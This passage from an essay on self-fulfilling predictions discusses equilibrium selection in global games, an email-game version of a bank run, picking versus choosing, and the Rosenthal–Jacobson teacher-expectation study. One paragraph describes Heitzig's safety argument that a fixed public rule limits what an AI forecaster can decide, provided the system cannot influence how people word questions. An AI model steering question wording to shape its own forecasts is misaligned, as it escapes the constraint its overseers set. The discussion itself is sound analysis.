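Werner Güth's product-of-losses rule gives the same answer for any number of depositors, which is hard to believe when one withdrawal ruins everyone who stays. Harsanyi and Selten imagine an outside observer who thinks each depositor's confidence in the others is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The observer therefore expects each depositor to stay with probability 1 − w, independently of the rest. In the last column, a depositor at the cutoff thinks her reading is equally likely to have any rank among the n readings, so the chance that all the others read a lower w and stay is 1/n.

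*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the global-games result to any number of players and actions, if higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to the others. A single outcome still remains as the errors shrink to zero, but which one may depend on the exact distribution of the errors.

The most damaging result for selection by slight uncertainty is that a suitable small change in players' beliefs can select any rationalizable action. Weinstein and Yildiz show this in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007). One of their examples builds on Ariel Rubinstein's email game, and we can restate it for the two depositors.

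Suppose w is either 0.6 or 1.4, with equal probability, and only the first depositor sees which. If w is 0.6, her computer automatically sends a message to the second depositor. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has an even chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

If w is 1.4, the first depositor withdraws whatever the other does. If the second depositor has heard nothing, he thinks w is 1.4 with probability ⅔, so he withdraws too. Now suppose the first depositor has sent a message and heard nothing back. The probability that her message got lost, rather than the reply, is ⅔, and if it did, the second depositor withdraws. Staying is therefore worth at most ⅓ to her, so she withdraws and takes 0.6. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations, so both always withdraw.

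If we replace 1.4 with −0.2, withdrawing would cost money in the other case, so the first depositor stays in that case. At every later step, a depositor thinks the probability that the other will stay is at least ⅔, which is more than 0.6, so both always stay.

After a hundred confirmations, each depositor knows that w is 0.6, knows that the other knows it, and so on through many levels. They still withdraw in one version and stay in the other because of a value that both know w doesn't have. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that such changes are always possible in games with finitely many players and actions, if each action would be best under some possible payoffs whatever the other players did. An observer who can check only finitely many levels of belief therefore can't confirm any prediction beyond what all rationalizable actions have in common. When w is 0.6, both withdrawing and staying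 are rationalizable, so the observer can't confirm a prediction of either.

The result depends on which changes count as small. Both versions of the email game start with an even chance that w is not 0.6. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris require the initial probabilities to be close as well, and Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that a nearby model can then select withdrawing but not staying. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that Weinstein and Yildiz's condition drops every assumption about payoffs that the players share, and that this test is unnecessarily demanding in many settings.

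These objections are fair when someone knows how the players got their information. An analyst with good data on how depositors learn about a bank has a factual reason to prefer one kind of uncertainty, so the selection is not arbitrary. But the payoffs alone don't provide that information, just as f doesn't provide a baseline. An analyst who adds a little uncertainty only to get a single answer is making an arbitrary choice, like the programmer choosing between a small discount and a small penalty per step.

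### Picking and choosing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish two ways of taking one option from several. People choose when they prefer one option to the others. They pick when they are indifferent but still have to take one, as with identical tins of soup in a supermarket. Picking isn't irrational, since a shopper who refused to take any tin without a reason to prefer it would get no soup.

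Buyers of the two phone chargers can reasonably let somebody pick for them, because they only want to own the same kind as everyone else. The companies that make the chargers would object to an arbitrary pick. In the bank example, an oracle with no preferences could pick arbitrarily between 0.1 and 0.9, but the depositors aren't indifferent, because the oracle would also be making a choice about their savings.

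One reply is that an arbitrary rule is good enough if someone fixes it in advance and makes it public. This is convincing when the aim is to limit what an AI system can decide. Heitzig separates three meanings of "unbiased": the system has nothing left to select, swapping the names changes nothing, and the answer includes every forecast that would be correct alone. His safety argument depends only on the first. Even a crude rule such as "always announce the highest self-consistent forecast" would meet that requirement, provided the system can't influence how people word the question.

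A fixed rule also helps when consistency matters more than the particular answer. A country needs a rule about which side of the road to drive on, and either side will do if everyone knows the rule. Bloise and colleagues similarly call a consistent selection criterion "unavoidable" for recursive utility, though they then argue for a particular one.

Publishing the rule lets people with something at stake object before anyone applies it, which may be harder to do afterwards. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling predictions produce no error signals, because a prediction that comes true seems to need no correction. Nobody then has an obvious occasion to ask whether a different prediction would have been better, or who is responsible for the result.

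Their main example is an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported in 1968. The researchers gave children at an elementary school an intelligence test and told teachers that it had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable progress. In fact, they had selected about 20 per cent of the children at random. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more IQ points than the others, though later reviewers have warned against overstating the size of such effects. The selection was neutral and the results seemed to confirm the prediction, but a child left off the list would have had good reason to complain.

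The experiment also shows that making a rule public can change how people react. If the researchers had admitted that the list was random, the teachers would have had no reason to expect more of those children, and the effect would probably have disappeared. A bank run could still happen after the same admission. If a newspaper said it was printing 0.9 because of a coin toss, a depositor who expected others to withdraw would still have to withdraw first. Depositors could fairly ask why the newspaper had used a coin when 0.1 would have been just as accurate and far less harmful.
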